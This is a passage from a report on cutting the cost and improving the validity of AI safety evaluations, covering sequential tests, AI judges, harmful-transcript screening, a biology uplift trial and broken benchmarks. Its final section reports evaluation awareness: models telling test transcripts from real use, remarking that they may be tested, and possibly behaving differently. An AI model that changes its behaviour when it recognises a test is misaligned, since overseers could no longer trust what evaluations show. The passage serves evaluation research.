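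None of the nine settings triggered the safeguard, which by default applies only to estimates below 1%, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data. When the true success rate was 0.65%, the tool without the safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. However, this experiment raised the safeguard's threshold to 10%. At the default threshold, an early estimate of 2.7% would have been too high to trigger the safeguard, so it might not have started in time.

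The tool also protects only against missing rare successes. If a tester scores each safe run as a success, a model that causes harm in 1% of runs scores 99%, and the tool treats that as a high score it can estimate quickly. The tester can avoid this by scoring the harmful action as the success, so the same model scores 1%.

### Stopping once the decision is clear

If a developer's threshold is a 25% success rate and the model succeeds in 18 of its first 20 attempts, a more precise estimate won't change the decision. Pilditch distinguishes stopping a test once the estimate reaches a given precision from stopping once the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and traces this kind of sequential testing to Abraham Wald's work on quality control in the 1940s.

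Wald's test compares two possible rates. Suppose a developer wants to release a model without added safeguards if the true success rate is 20% and add safeguards if it is 30%, with at most a 5% chance of the wrong decision in either case. The developer keeps a running total, adding ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.405, after each success and subtracting ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.134, after each failure. The developer adds the safeguards if the total reaches 2.94, which is ln(0.95/0.05), and releases the model without them if the total falls to −2.94. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 199 trials.

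| True success rate | Average trials before stopping |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 28 |
| 20% | about 103 |
| 25% | about 160 |
| 30% | about 94 |
| 80% | about 10 |

The sequential test protects against error equally well with about half the trials when the model's rate is 20% or 30%, and with far fewer when the rate is nowhere near the threshold. It saves the fewest trials at 25%, where an individual test can run well past 199 trials, so the developer should also set a maximum.

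The developer has to choose a valid stopping rule before the test starts. If it instead runs an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate, checks the result at five equally spaced points, and stops at the first alarm, the false alarm rate rises to about 14%.

Waiting for each result also takes time, and a single long agent run can last most of a day. Testers with only a few days before release may do better to run trials in batches and check the total after each batch, even if they pay for some trials they turn out not to need.

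### Why agent tests shrink less

Hugging Face collected estimates of how far researchers have cut different tests while keeping nearly the same ranking of models.

| Type of test | Reported reduction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | 100 to 200 times | HELM, a large collection of language tests |
| Agent tasks | 2 to 3.5 times | tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time |
| Tasks that involve training a model | about 1 (no saving) | no general method exists |

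Results from other tests support the figures for fixed questions. Hugging Face cites work that cut MMLU, a knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, and a combined leaderboard from 29,000 questions to 180.

Agent tests have far fewer tasks to cut. Agent leaderboards usually run only the 165 questions in GAIA's public validation set, and PaperBench has 20 papers. If an agent solves half of those 165 questions, the score from one pass has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. A test 3.5 times shorter would have 47 questions and a standard error of about 7 points, if those questions are typical of the whole set, and a test 100 times shorter would have one or two questions. Each result is also noisier, because an agent may take a different route on every attempt. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a task that separated past agents well may not do so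 for an agent with different tools.

The method behind the agent figure is a simple version of choosing items by Fisher information. It keeps tasks that agents solve between 30% and 70% of the time, for which P(1 − P) is at least 0.21, close to its maximum of 0.25. But it also removes every task that past agents almost never solved, and a new dangerous capability would first appear on those tasks. Bova's simulations showed how much a test can lose without them.

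When a test involves training a model, the training is the expensive part, and it is also what the tester needs to observe. For example, to evaluate one type of neural network on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, researchers train it for 12 hours on each of 16 datasets at each of five learning rates (a setting that controls the size of training steps). The 80 runs take 960 hours on a high-end processor and cost about $2,400. Dropping half the datasets would halve the cost, but researchers would then have no direct evidence about the kinds of physics they dropped. The reduction of "about 1" means only that nobody has a general method for shortening such tests yet. It may still be possible to shorten them.

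Removing most of a test's questions may save little money. Spagliardi and colleagues paid about $100 to run 29 models on both SafetyBench and WMDP Bio, or less than $4 per model. Removing 94% of those questions saves about $3 per model. Shortening the $2,829 GAIA pass by a factor of 3.5 would save about $2,000. Testers have been most successful at shortening tests that were already cheap. A later section considers using cheap tests to decide where to spend money on expensive ones.

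### Whether the saving carries over to a new model

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, with coverage up to August 2026, and concludes that no reduction is safe for every benchmark. The number of items a test needs depends on the smallest difference that matters, how much results vary, and how often the tester can accept being wrong. Random sampling often works about as well as more elaborate methods. A subset that preserves the overall ranking can still distort the gaps between models or swap two models with close scores.

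A major risk, greatest for the newest models, is that a new model behaves differently from the models used to choose the items. Ling and colleagues cite evidence that the advantage of chosen items over random ones may shrink after a large jump in capability. Spagliardi and colleagues' results don't test this, because they held out models at random, and most of those probably had contemporaries or close relatives among the rest. Li and colleagues ran a harder test, holding out newer models and whole model families, and report that the item parameters carried over reasonably well. But their benchmarks measured ordinary knowledge and reasoning, where a new model is less likely than on a safety test to fail in a way that no earlier model did.

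Ling and colleagues recommend checking short tests against newly released models and updating the tests when they stop separating models well. When a short test can't reliably distinguish two models, they would leave the comparison unresolved or keep testing. They consider short tests most useful during development, while formal reports may still need the full version.

That division suits safety testing. Suppose a developer checks 50 intermediate versions of a model during training with 5% of the test items, then runs the full test on the version it plans to release. It runs the equivalent of 3.5 full tests instead of 51. The final test can still reveal a failure that the shorter tests missed before the model is released, but the developer may have to undo weeks of training to fix it.

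## Combining many cheap measurements with a few expensive ones

A tester can also save money without dropping items by measuring most of them cheaply and using a few expensive measurements to estimate how far off the cheap ones are. The cheap measurement might use an AI judge instead of a human expert, or a small token budget instead of a large one. The tester can then use the expensive results to remove the systematic error in the cheap ones. The savings depend mainly on how well the cheap result predicts the expensive one for individual items.

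### Correcting a cheap average

Suppose the developer has 4,000 transcripts of its model attempting hacking exercises and wants to know how often the attacks worked. Grading a transcript costs $100 with an expert and $1 with an AI judge. The judge grades all 4,000 and marks 26% as successes. The expert grades 200 chosen at random and marks 25% as successes, while the judge marks 28% of the same 200 as successes.

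The judge's two averages suggest that the 200 transcripts happened to contain slightly too many successes. The control-variate estimator uses this to adjust the expert's average:

estimate = expert average on n items + α × (cheap average on all N items − cheap average on the n items)

The best α is ρ times the standard deviation of the expert's grades divided by that of the judge's, where ρ is the correlation between their grades on the same item. If both mark the same 49 of the 200 transcripts as successes, ρ is 0.90 and α is 0.87. The estimate is then 25% − 0.87 × 2 points, or 23.3%. The judge counts too many successes, but this bias cancels out because it affects both of the judge's averages.

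A share ρ² of the variance in the expert's grades is predictable from the judge's, and the tester can average that part over all N items. The remaining 1 − ρ² shows up only in the n items that the expert graded. If σ² is the variance of a single expert grade,

variance of the estimate = σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

In the example, the combined estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 3.1 points from the 200 expert grades alone. Getting to 1.5 points with only expert grades would take about 870 of them and cost $87,000 instead of $24,000.

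*Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) works out the best way to divide a budget between cheap and expensive measurements. With one cheap measurement and the best split, the cost relative to expensive testing alone, for the same precision, is

relative cost = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ × √(c_cheap/c_expensive))²

The table assumes that a cheap measurement costs 1% as much as an expensive one.

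| Correlation | Cheap measurements per expensive one | Cost falls by a factor of | Limit if cheap measurements were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 70 | 17 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

A correlation of 0.7 between cheap and expert measurements leaves about half the variance for the expert measurements to resolve. Combining the two can even cost more than expensive testing alone. On PaperBench, the lighter version's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the full test's. At that correlation, the lighter version is worth adding only if it costs less than about 6.5% of the full price, and it costs several times that threshold.

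The price ratio also has to include everything the tester pays for. If each transcript costs $10 to produce, the factor of 3.6 falls to about 2, because using the judge saves the expert's time but not the cost of producing the transcripts.

Dropping the expert altogether would save the tester more, but *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (2026) points out that replacing the expensive measurement with the cheap one introduces bias, which the control variate avoids.

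### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this correction to predictions from any machine-learning system. To estimate an average, the tester takes the average prediction and subtracts the average error found on the expert-graded items. In the example, the judge overcounts by 3 points, so the estimate is about 23%. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator". The paper provides confidence intervals for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients that are valid however bad the predictions are. The basic version requires that the expert-graded items come from the same distribution as the rest and are not in the predictor's training data.

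This simple version amounts to fixing α at 1. In the example, that only raises the standard error from 1.5 to 1.6 points, but with a weak judge it can make the estimate less precise than using expert grades alone. If the two sets of grades vary equally and cheap grades are unlimited, the variance is 2(1 − ρ) times that of expert grades alone, so at a correlation of 0.3, adding the judge makes the variance 40% larger. Later versions tune α to prevent this.

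Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, add prices to the method and calculate how often to buy the expensive rating. With α at 1, the best fraction of items to send to the expert is

√((c_cheap/c_expensive) × E/(V − E))

where E is the average squared difference between the two ratings and V is the variance of the expert's. For pass-or-fail grades, E is simply how often the two disagree. The judge and the expert disagree on 8 of the 200 transcripts, or 4%, so the developer should send the expert about one transcript in 19.

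If E is nearly as large as V, the cheap rating doesn't help this estimator and the formula no longer applies. This can easily happen when failures are rare. If 2% of transcripts contain harmful behaviour and the judge is wrong on 4%, E is 0.04 and V is about 0.02, so the expert should grade everything. Tuning α recovers some of the benefit. If the judge in this example catches every harmful transcript and all its errors are false flags, a tuned estimate costs about 22% less than using the expert alone.

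A tester can save more by sending the expert the items on which the cheap ratings are least certain, then reweighting the results to keep the estimate unbiased. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and their colleagues used this method to estimate how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena, a collection of head-to-head comparisons between chatbots. For a typical error of 5 points, they needed about 40% of the usual budget when they set up the method using comparisons between other models. The gains were smaller when they had to learn the settings from 200 fully rated examples. On a question-answering test with human grades, choosing items by uncertainty was little better than choosing them at random, because the uncertainty of the cheap ratings didn't vary much between items.

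A tester may want to check whether the corrected estimate is more accurate than a plain average of the expert grades, but reusing those grades for the check gives misleading results. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with results broken down by subgroup, shows that such a check overstates the accuracy of an estimate built directly from the grades and understates the accuracy of one that ignores them. The paper derives a correction for this.

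### The limit on AI judges

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best correction of its grades can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. "No more accurate" here means that the judge's grades are correct no more often than the model passes. The result applies to pass-or-fail grades when experts label randomly chosen items and the estimate is unbiased, and it holds even if using the judge costs nothing.

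If cheap grades are free and unlimited, the variance formula reduces to (1 − ρ²) × σ²/n, so the share of expert labels saved is ρ². To prove the theorem, it is therefore enough to show that ρ² can't exceed one half.

Suppose the model fails on 10% of items and the judge is wrong on 10%. A judge with that error rate saves the most expert labels if it flags every failure and an equal number of correct answers. Unflagged answers are then all correct, while each flagged answer has a 50% chance of being a failure and needs an expert to check it. The flagged items are a fifth of the total and have a variance of 0.25 each, so they contribute 0.05 to the average variance. Without the judge, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the judge saves 44% of the labels. If the failure rate and the judge's error rate fall together, the best possible saving approaches 50%. With both rates at 10% but the judge's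 errors split equally between missed failures and false flags, it saves only 20%.

In a safety test, a judge's usefulness depends on how its error rate compares with the rate at which the model misbehaves, whatever their general abilities. Suppose a model behaves safely in 99% of transcripts and a judge agrees with experts on 97%. Despite its high agreement, the judge makes three times as many errors as the model has failures, and it can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most 24%. A judge that called every transcript safe would agree with experts 99% of the time but wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed at all.

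Judges can also rank models wrongly if their grades aren't corrected. Suppose a judge grades a two-choice test by comparing each answer with its own, and every model is right wherever the judge is right. A better model is then right on more of the questions that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those answers as mistakes, so it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible saving for real judges on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chatbot test graded by experts. With pass-or-fail judgments, the saving was under half, and often far smaller, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B on MMLU. Replacing those judgments with the probability that a judge assigned to each answer helped somewhat. With a strong judge, it raised the saving to slightly over half for a model 5% less accurate than the judge.

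The limit is much looser for judges that make few errors. If a judge errs a tenth as often as the model fails, the theorem allows savings of up to a factor of 20. A judge can be this accurate when grading is much easier than the task. For example, a simple program can confirm that a hacking agent found a hidden password, even if the program could never find the password itself.

The 60% saving on Chatbot Arena exceeds half but doesn't contradict the theorem. The cheap rater was a small model trained to predict the expensive rater, which was a vote among AI outputs. The method also concentrated the expensive ratings on uncertain items, which the theorem doesn't cover. Dorner and colleagues tested a simpler way of concentrating labels, by dividing the items into groups, and found that adding a judge still rarely saved more than half the labels when the model being tested was as good as the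 judge.

### Using outside knowledge about the judge

A tester who already knows something about a judge's error rates can get around the theorem, which assumes that the expert labels are the only source of that knowledge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. If a fraction r of transcripts is harmful, then

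share flagged = r × (true-positive rate) + (1 − r) × (false-positive rate)

Suppose the judge flags 6% of transcripts and catches 90% of harmful ones. A false-positive rate of 2% implies that 4.5% of the transcripts are harmful, while a rate of 4% implies 2.3%. Running the judge on more transcripts won't narrow that range, because it comes from the tester's uncertainty about the judge's false-positive rate.

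A judge's error rates on one kind of material may be wrong for another. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two AI judges to look for wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images. Correcting the judges' results with error rates from other image sets put the share of wrong labels between 37% and 58%. Using error rates measured against human labels from the benchmark itself gave 40%, close to the 36% estimated directly from the human labels.

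Another approach needs no expert labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) compares several imperfect judges and infers their error rates from how often they disagree. The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent after accounting for features such as item difficulty. Judges trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, and the method would then count their agreement as accuracy. The paper favors methods that use expert labels when a tester can get them.

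### Screening in two stages

Sometimes the developer wants to find the harmful transcripts themselves, perhaps to fix whatever caused them. It can run a cheap judge on everything and pay experts to read only what the judge flags. A harmful transcript then has to get through both stages to count as found. If their errors are independent,

overall detection power = (power of the cheap stage) × (power of the expensive stage)

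If a cheap judge passes the transcripts it flags to an expert, and each catches 90% of the harmful transcripts it receives, together they catch 81%. The expert can't recover what the judge discards, so the judge needs a low threshold for flagging, even though this produces many false alarms.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are harmful, the expert recognises 90% of the harmful ones, and prices are the same as before. A strict screen catches 90% of the harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, while a loose one catches 99% and wrongly flags 10%.

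| Method | Transcripts the expert reads | Harmful ones found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reads everything | 10,000 | 90 | $1,000,000 |
| Loose screen | 1,089 | 89 | $118,900 |
| Strict screen | 189 | 81 | $28,900 |

The loose screen finds almost as many cases as reading everything, at about an eighth of the cost. Most of that money goes to having the expert review its 990 false alarms, but the expert dismisses most of them, so few end up in the final result. The strict screen costs $90,000 less and misses eight more cases. The choice between them depends on whether finding those eight cases is worth $90,000.

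If the two stages tend to miss the same transcripts, the overall power is higher than the product of their individual powers. For two stages with 90% power each, it lies between 80% and 90%, reaching 90% only if they miss exactly the same transcripts. But shared misses make the screen hard to check. If the experts miss every harmful transcript that the judge misses, a tester who measures the judge only on harmful transcripts the experts recognised will wrongly conclude that it catches everything.

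A screen can also work well on one kind of data and fail on another. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a human annotator identified wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard. The pair of judges found about two thirds of them in images from some sources, but almost none in images from ImageNet-A.

A tester can look for such gaps by having the expert read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge didn't flag. Suppose the expert reads 300 of the 9,811 transcripts that the strict screen passed and finds nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to about 98 of the 9,811 could still be harmful, even if the expert never makes a mistake. The 300 readings cost $30,000, more than the screening.

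If the aim is only to learn whether a model ever does something harmful, extra runs can make up for some of the lost power. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of runs and the two stages catch 81% of cases, a 95% chance of catching it at least once takes 369 runs, compared with 299 if every case were caught. This works only if the misses are random, because extra runs can't help when the judge always misses the behaviour.

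### Spending more only on close calls

A tester comparing several models can give each one a short test and continue only with those whose results remain uncertain. Flash-HELM applies this idea to HELM. In their survey, Ling and colleagues group it with staged methods, which run a sample of the test items, check whether the score or rank is settled, and run more only if it isn't. They also describe tests in which a cheap judge scores the easy cases and a better judge scores the uncertain ones.

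Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, also take the price of each model into account. Their method gives every model a few items, ranks the models, and looks for neighbours in the ranking that it can't yet separate with 95% confidence. It then chooses which model to test next by calculating

value of another item = (standard error)² / ((items so far + 1) × price per item)

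Testing either model in a close pair reduces the uncertainty about which is better, so the method favours the one that is cheaper to test. If two models' results are equally noisy, one that costs ten times as much per item is tested on roughly a third as many items. Testing stops when every neighbouring pair is settled or the budget runs out, and the tester can report any unsettled pairs as ties.

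Balkır and colleagues tried the method on five text-generation tasks, ranking four models at a time with 2% of the items. The average rank correlation with the full test (Kendall's τ) was 0.75, so about one pair in eight was in the wrong order. Random sampling at the same cost scored 0.13 lower. Of the pairs marked as settled, 99% were in the right order, so most of the mistakes were in pairs marked as uncertain. Stopping early saved 39% of the cost compared with giving every model the same number of items. The savings cover the cost of calibrating the items only after about 70 more models have been tested.

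For a safety decision, a tester can apply the same principle by comparing each model with a danger threshold instead of with its neighbours. The short test would clear only models far below the threshold. This works only if the short test can reveal the danger at all, which a low token cap can prevent.

### Forecasting a high-budget score

Testers could avoid that problem if they could reliably estimate high-budget performance from cheaper runs. AISI lists whether this is possible as an open question and is developing methods to do it.

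Success with a small token budget is, on its own, a poor predictor of success with a large one. In the earlier example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Even if the model would also solve every small-budget success with the large budget, the correlation between the two results is only 0.35. Using the small-budget results as a control variate would save about 2% of the cost, assuming that every run uses its full budget. The model fails nearly all the exercises with the small budget, so those results do little to separate the exercises it would solve with the large budget from those it wouldn't. A measure of partial progress, such as how many steps of an attack the agent completed, might predict the large-budget result better.

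The tester could also extrapolate the capability curve. If success rises by 5.4 points with each doubling of tokens, as in that example, the tester could measure the rise from 2 million to 4 million tokens and project it to 50 million. With 100 runs, the standard error of the measured rise is about 2.3 points. The projection covers 4.6 doublings, so the error grows to more than 10 points. A forecast of 30% would then have a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 51%, which is too wide to show whether the success rate is above a 25% threshold.

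That calculation assumes the line stays straight, but in *When Agents Slow Down* the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then declined. A line fitted near the peak will therefore overestimate results at higher token budgets, while one fitted before the peak may underestimate them.

The best way to use tokens can also change with the budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, picking the best of several separate attempts solved 80% of the tasks, while an agent that revised its work in response to feedback solved 58% and came last of four strategies. With 5,000 tokens, the revising agent came first with 93%, while the separate attempts solved 78%. A tester who chose a scaffold based on the 1,000-token runs would have chosen the wrong one for 5,000 tokens.

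AISI's published time horizons allow a rough check of a simple forecast, which assumes that extra tokens lengthen two models' horizons by the same factor. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a factor of six. Multiplying the frontier's 2-hour horizon at the smaller budget by six gives 12 hours. AISI's estimate is 14 hours, so the forecast would have been about 14% too low. This is a single case with rounded figures, checked after the fact. Newer models in AISI's tests gain more from extra tokens, so forecasts that reuse an older model's factor will tend to be too low.

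*TokenCast* (2026) predicts, partway through an agent's run, how many more tokens the run will use. Across four benchmarks and six models, its average error was 14.5% lower than that of the strongest competing method. In replays of recorded runs, a budget guided by the forecasts let as many runs finish as a fixed budget did, with 21% fewer tokens. The forecasts could help a tester plan an expensive evaluation, but they don't predict whether the agent will succeed.

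### Predicting task length from general benchmarks

Measuring a time horizon takes many long agent runs, whereas scores on general benchmarks are often already public. A forecaster could combine those scores into an index, plot it against the measured horizons of earlier models, and use the plot to estimate the horizon of a new one. Ling and colleagues describe similar methods that predict a model's score on a skipped benchmark from its scores on completed ones. They warn that, as with shortened tests, the relationship may not hold for a new model.

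Even when the line fits well, a forecast can have a wide range. Suppose earlier models typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. A forecast of 10 hours then has a 95% range of about 4.5 to 22 hours, assuming the new model follows the same line. This may be precise enough to follow a trend over several years, but not to decide whether one model has passed a 14-hour threshold.

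The forecast also applies only to the token budget that testers used to measure the earlier horizons. Overall progress can hide setbacks on particular tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

A few full-budget runs can expose a badly wrong forecast for little money. Suppose a model's forecast success rate with 50 million tokens is 5%, but the true rate is 30%. The developer runs 20 different exercises at the full budget, for about $200 at AISI's average cost, and rejects the forecast if the model succeeds in at least four. This test has an 89% chance of exposing the error, and would have less than a 2% chance of rejecting the forecast if it were right.

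## Whether a cheap test measures the same thing

The corrections in the last section all need at least a few expensive measurements of the model being tested. A tester who skips the expensive test completely has to assume that the cheap one measures the same thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language conferences, uses the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. It notes that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

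Written questions about laboratory work are a proxy for how much a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Across past models, scores on these questions and the ability to help have probably risen together, partly because newer models have been better at almost everything. Shoe size predicts reading ability among children in the same way, because both increase with age. If a developer trains its next model on questions like those in the written test, the score will go up, but the model's usefulness in a laboratory may hardly change. Training the model to interpret photographs of cell cultures could make it more useful in a laboratory with little effect on its score.

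Few past models have results on both kinds of test, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is uncertain. With five models and a measured correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.99.

### The condition for a substitute

Medical researchers have the same problem. Waiting to see whether a drug helps patients live longer can take years, so a trial may instead measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a change in the patient's heartbeat. Surrogate endpoints can be badly misleading. For example, regulators approved drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats because they mistakenly believed the drugs would reduce deaths.

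In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate should give a valid test of whether a treatment has any effect on the true outcome. In practice, this means that once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment doesn't improve our prediction of the outcome:

P(true outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(true outcome | surrogate)

For an AI test, the surrogate is the cheap test's score, and the true outcome is the result of the expensive test, or the harm itself. The treatment is whatever makes one model different from another, such as how its developer trained it. Suppose two models both score 60% on a written biology test. The first reached that score through general training, and 15% of the novices it advises succeed in the laboratory. The second was trained on similar questions, and only 7% of its novices succeed. Knowing how the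 models were trained improves the prediction beyond what the score alone allows, so the condition fails, even if the written score correlates strongly with laboratory success across models.

Prentice called the condition rather restrictive. Molenberghs (2002) adds that it is hard to verify and is equivalent to Prentice's original definition only when outcomes are binary, such as alive or dead. A surrogate that works for one drug works for another only if both act on the disease through the same pathway. The AI equivalent would be a written test that tracked how dangerous models were while developers improved them by training them on more text, but stopped tracking it once developers began training them to use tools.

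### Written biology tests and laboratory work

By mid-2025, the leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that ability helps beginners in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves a set of tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had their safety classifiers switched off, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

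The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI access did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The written scores would have been far off as a forecast of laboratory success. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write biology benchmark questions in technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Much laboratory skill is also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models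 more did no better at growing cells, so more practice with the same tools might not have helped much.

### A costly test can also be weak

The trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time in the laboratory but had little chance of detecting a large effect. If five people succeeded with the internet alone, at least 13 of the 77 with AI access would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant in the trial's one-sided test. If AI access doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, about ten would succeed on average. Adding up the probabilities of all significant results, the trial had about a 28% chance of detecting this doubling.

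The trial would therefore miss a doubling about seven times in ten. Someone who thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely should still give the doubling a chance of about 43% after learning only that the result was not significant.

Hong and colleagues report a similar problem. They calculate that their study had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the success rate they actually found, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would require about 280 people per group and, with the same attendance, about 83,000 hours in the laboratory.

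The researchers also got information from the same participants using measures other than the main one. They pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both lowering the chance of success by about a quarter and more than doubling it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. They also divided the tasks after the first into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them, which suggests that the models gave some help.

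But reaching an intermediate step is itself a surrogate for finishing the task. The AI group was behind only at the last step of the DNA task, so its lead at the earlier steps didn't last.

Even this trial was a proxy for a real attack. Participants had an equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. The models were from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues say the trial may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence against treating scores on written tests as laboratory success rates, but it can't show that a newer model would give little help.

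### Flaws that more runs cannot fix

A test can also be invalid for much simpler reasons, such as a faulty grader. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two requirements. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should report success only if the agent completed the task.

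The customer-service test τ-bench fails the first requirement. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and an agent is supposed to recognise this. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks without knowing any of the rules. When Kapoor and colleagues ran 50 of those tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% for $52.78 and o3 scored 20% for $45.03. Running GPT-5 on them ten times would have cost about $530 and estimated its score more precisely, but it would not have shown that an agent could score higher by returning empty responses, at almost no cost.

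Such flaws are common. Zhu and colleagues examined ten agent benchmarks and found that seven broke the first requirement and seven broke the second. On a benchmark of freelance software jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit software vulnerabilities, using their checklist reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points. That is more than the 25% threshold in the hacking example, so an error that large could lead a developer to add safeguards that a model doesn't need.

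Other flaws make models look weaker than they are. SWE-bench Verified grades software-repair tasks by running hidden tests on the model's code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs each. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that required details missing from the instructions. The repeated runs helped identify which problems to check, but more runs could not have shown why the model was failing.

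The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that couldn't guess the missing details would score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Models could also pass by relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes it remembered for the software being tested. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the problems or their solutions from memory. Averaging over more runs would not correct for the missing details or the memorised answers.

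Inspection can take a lot of work and still miss flaws. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to create SWE-bench Verified, about 5,100 reviews in all, and these flaws still got through. The later audit had an advantage because the engineers could look where a strong model had repeatedly failed. OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. This may partly explain why larger token budgets barely raised SWE-Bench Pro scores in AISI's study, since extra tokens don't help a model guess an unstated requirement.

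AI models now make inspection cheaper. For SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter narrowed 731 tasks down to 286 suspicious ones. AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, judged 200 of these to be broken, while engineers examining them separately judged 249 to be broken. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review of its advanced mathematics benchmark had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

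*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's second-hand summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction but models stayed in roughly the same order. If so, the old version was good enough for ranking models but understated what they could do.

### Models that recognise a test

A test with no faulty items can still be invalid if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asking the models to tell them apart. Its score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1.

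The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each company's family did best. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) gave figures of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts, but it used different transcripts and questions, so the difference between the two benchmarks isn't evidence of a trend. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, underestimated recognition by up to 0.08.

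Models' outputs sometimes include unprompted remarks that they may be being tested. Anthropic reported such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later on. Counting these remarks gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts could be distinguished from real ones using the internal activations of all six models it studied, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale.

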